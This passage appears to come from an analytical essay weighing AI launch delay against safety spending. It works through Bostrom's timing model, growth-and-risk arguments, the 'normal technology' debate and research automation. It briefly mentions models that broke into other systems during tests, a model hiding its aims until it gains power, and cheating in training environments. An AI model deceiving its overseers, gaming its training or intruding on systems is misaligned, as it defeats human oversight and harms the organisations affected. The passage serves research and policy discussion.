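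The more realistic choice is when to launch. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent, which adds an average of 28 years of life per person (2 percent of 1,400). But in Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year and lose their 80 percent chance at the 1,400 years, an average loss of about 28 years per person. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months.

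In general, the planner waits until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *k* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The eight months depend heavily on these inputs. All rows after the first are new calculations:

| Change to the example | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
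| None | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People die at today's actual rate | 11 years | 6.2% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 11 years | 6.4% |
| The planner only wants to avoid extinction, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of it each year | 29 years | 0.9% |

The second row corrects a weakness in the model. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of eight billion. His model uses 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left, but most people are young and their deaths will come late. The model therefore overstates the cost of a short delay about threefold. (The true wait would be slightly less than 11 years, since the people alive today are getting older.)

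The last row shows how much depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). A commenter on the online version objected that society shouldn't base its decisions on existing people alone. Someone replied that governments consider an even narrower group, because they give little weight to people in other countries.

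Even Bostrom's results support more delay than AI companies have chosen. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks and at most 11 days, far less than eight months. In Gan's race model, the risk is 75 percent and safety research cuts it by about 64 percent a year. With those inputs, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 40 months, and Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff. So Bostrom and Gan disagree more about how fast safety research works than about how much harm waiting does.

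Spending looks even better than delay in this model. In the original example, choosing the best launch date instead of launching immediately adds less than one year to the average person's expected life. If more funding let safety research remove half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, that expected life would grow by about 150 years. If advanced AI would prevent even a tenth of the world's deaths, each day of delay would mean 17,000 more deaths. At $10 million per life, that loss is $170 billion, or about three-quarters of the optimal annual safety spending in the earlier estimate's middle case. A planner who believes in these benefits should be willing to spend a lot to make a shorter wait safe.

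Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he favours moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely. In his calculations with rapid early safety gains, that pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. A badly run pause could do harm in other ways:

- If it comes too early and nothing seems to go wrong, people may refuse to pause again when it would help.
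- Work may move to the military or to less careful countries.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends.

These dangers argue for a late, well-monitored pause. They don't apply to money for safety research.

### Can speed lower the total risk?

Some economists think faster progress could make extinction less likely, which would be a reason to favor it even if cures and growth had no value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the danger of technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. If the annual risk depends only on which technologies the world has, passing through a dangerous stage in half the time halves the risk from that stage, while staying there forever makes catastrophe certain eventually. As societies grow richer, they will also give up more consumption for safety.

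In one of their examples, the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and rising slowly, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65 percent. A sudden leap that skips ten years of technological development raises that chance to 65.7 percent. Because this gain is small, using an AI to make the leap would lower the chance of survival if the AI had more than about a 1.1 percent chance of causing extinction.

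Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Suppose the risk at each moment is proportional to speed^ζ. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. A good safety policy widens the range of ζ in which faster progress lowers the total risk, but faster progress can still raise it. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes this as a reason not to slow progress at all, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their case for growth is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

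The most important question for AI is whether safety improves with technology or with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress. Speeding up technology can then turn a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI safety research resembles this example to the extent that it needs months of human work. If AI systems do most of the research, progress on safety depends less on how much time passes.

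The paper's main result also assumes that governments respond sensibly to the danger. The paper cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. The result is also about speeding up all technology at once, so it offers little evidence about speeding up AI while vaccines and safety research continue at their old pace.

### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI calls for emergency measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a future in which AI spreads through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, so that people have time to adapt and drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between what a model can do and what a useful product requires.

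Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with a large safety budget. They say they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent, humanity would still survive in the median outcome. A planner needs to know how likely the worst outcomes are, which a median forecast doesn't show.

Today's spending would be about right only if the risk were very low. If halving the removable risk costs $500 billion, a new calculation with the earlier formula finds that the current $7 billion a year is optimal at a ten-year extinction risk of about 1 in 2,100. At any lower risk, society spends too much. Some sceptics think the risk is that low, but *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim to show that it is.

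Events in 2026 have affected the essay's premises differently. Slow adoption still looks plausible for the economy as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in September was about $105 billion, only a third of 1 percent of US GDP, and some of it came from abroad. A gap between models and products also remains. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind.

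But slow adoption offers less protection against dangers that arise inside AI companies. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so how quickly the public adopted AI made no difference. AI can also speed up AI research before hospitals or banks adopt it. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that progress has disproved, or soon will disprove, some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The reply names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach might handle that risk fairly well, since they want society to build up its defences.

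*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, urges policymakers to "invest heavily in improving resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. It opposes nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because that approach relies on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take measures that cost more and achieve less. The paper therefore objects to certain kinds of restriction, and a planner who agreed with it could still want to spend far more on safety.

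### Safety research that makes AI more capable

A larger safety budget could also do harm by speeding up the technology it is meant to make safe. The usual example is training on human feedback, a safety technique that also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

Another complaint is that some "safety progress" is ordinary progress in ability under a different name. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single score based on its results on ordinary ability tests, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. On many safety tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, they followed it closely. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

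A close correlation means that a developer can raise its safety score just by training a better model. It doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities. If the developer counts that training as safety spending, safety effort is lower than reported and the underprovision gap is larger. The finding is therefore a reason to move money towards problems that better models don't solve by themselves, such as dangerous knowledge. The lag in reliability suggests that such problems remained in 2026.

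Gan's model gives a rough idea of the possible harm from spillovers. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent makes safety learning 36 percent faster. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project assumes, capability research gains the equivalent of at most three percentage points of compute. Each point shortens the 18-month takeoff by about three days, so the takeoff would end at most about nine days sooner. Researchers would still finish with more safety knowledge than they would have had otherwise, unless the takeoff ended nearly five months sooner.

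Compute is an imperfect measure of spillovers, because one discovery can be worth more than thousands of routine experiments. If another safety method proved as commercially useful as human-feedback training, it could bring forward more investment than the safety team's whole budget. A planner would therefore assess each project separately. Tests for dangerous abilities and better security for model weights help capability researchers little, while methods that make models follow instructions more reliably can help them a lot. The planner would also consider whether findings are published, because a finding kept inside one company speeds up only that company.

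This argument leaves out that spillovers also benefit customers, who gain when a method makes a model both safer and more useful. Companies will pay for such methods themselves, so public money does more good elsewhere.

### What would more money buy?

If safety research can't lower the risk, the planner should spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best in most versions of Jones's spending model once it counts every year's cost. Two results from August 2026 are relevant to how much extra research could achieve, but neither measured its effect on catastrophic risk.

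In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This result weakens the objection that the field has too few people to use more money. If a failure has a reliable test, a funder can buy computing power and let agents try many fixes.

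Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points either way, so 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

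Poor judgement makes research more expensive but not worthless. Suppose a funder chooses one proposal from each of 100 pairs, where each pair contains one useful project and every project costs $1 million. Human reviewers would fund 77 useful projects, at a cost of $1.3 million per useful project. The best model would fund 60, at $1.7 million each, and a coin toss would fund 50, at $2 million each. Mistakes would cost far more if useful proposals were much rarer than one in two. Still, the cost differences in this example are small compared with the uncertainty about the cost of halving the risk, which ranges from $35 billion to $5 trillion in the earlier estimates.

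It is less clear whether the agents' success extends to catastrophic risk. They worked on small models and on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. A model that hides its aims until it has real power might show no measurable failure beforehand, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Although the result is good evidence that spending can fix well-understood faults, it is weak evidence that spending can prevent extinction. That evidence would be stronger if well-understood faults and catastrophic failures had common causes, as Anthropic's experiment with cheating in practice environments suggests.

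Better research agents also affect when to spend money on safety. If the cost of a useful experiment halves every year, a planner who expects the danger in ten years would save much of the money for later, but one who expects it in two years can't wait. Even the planner with ten years might pay for reliable tests now, since automated researchers need them.

Slowing down may be worthwhile even if extra safety spending would achieve little. In Gan's model, extra months of delay help even when extra safety compute achieves almost nothing, because researchers keep learning from models already in use. Delay loses its value only if researchers also learn nothing over time. In that case, with a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately if the risk is 20 percent and never to launch if it is 50 percent.
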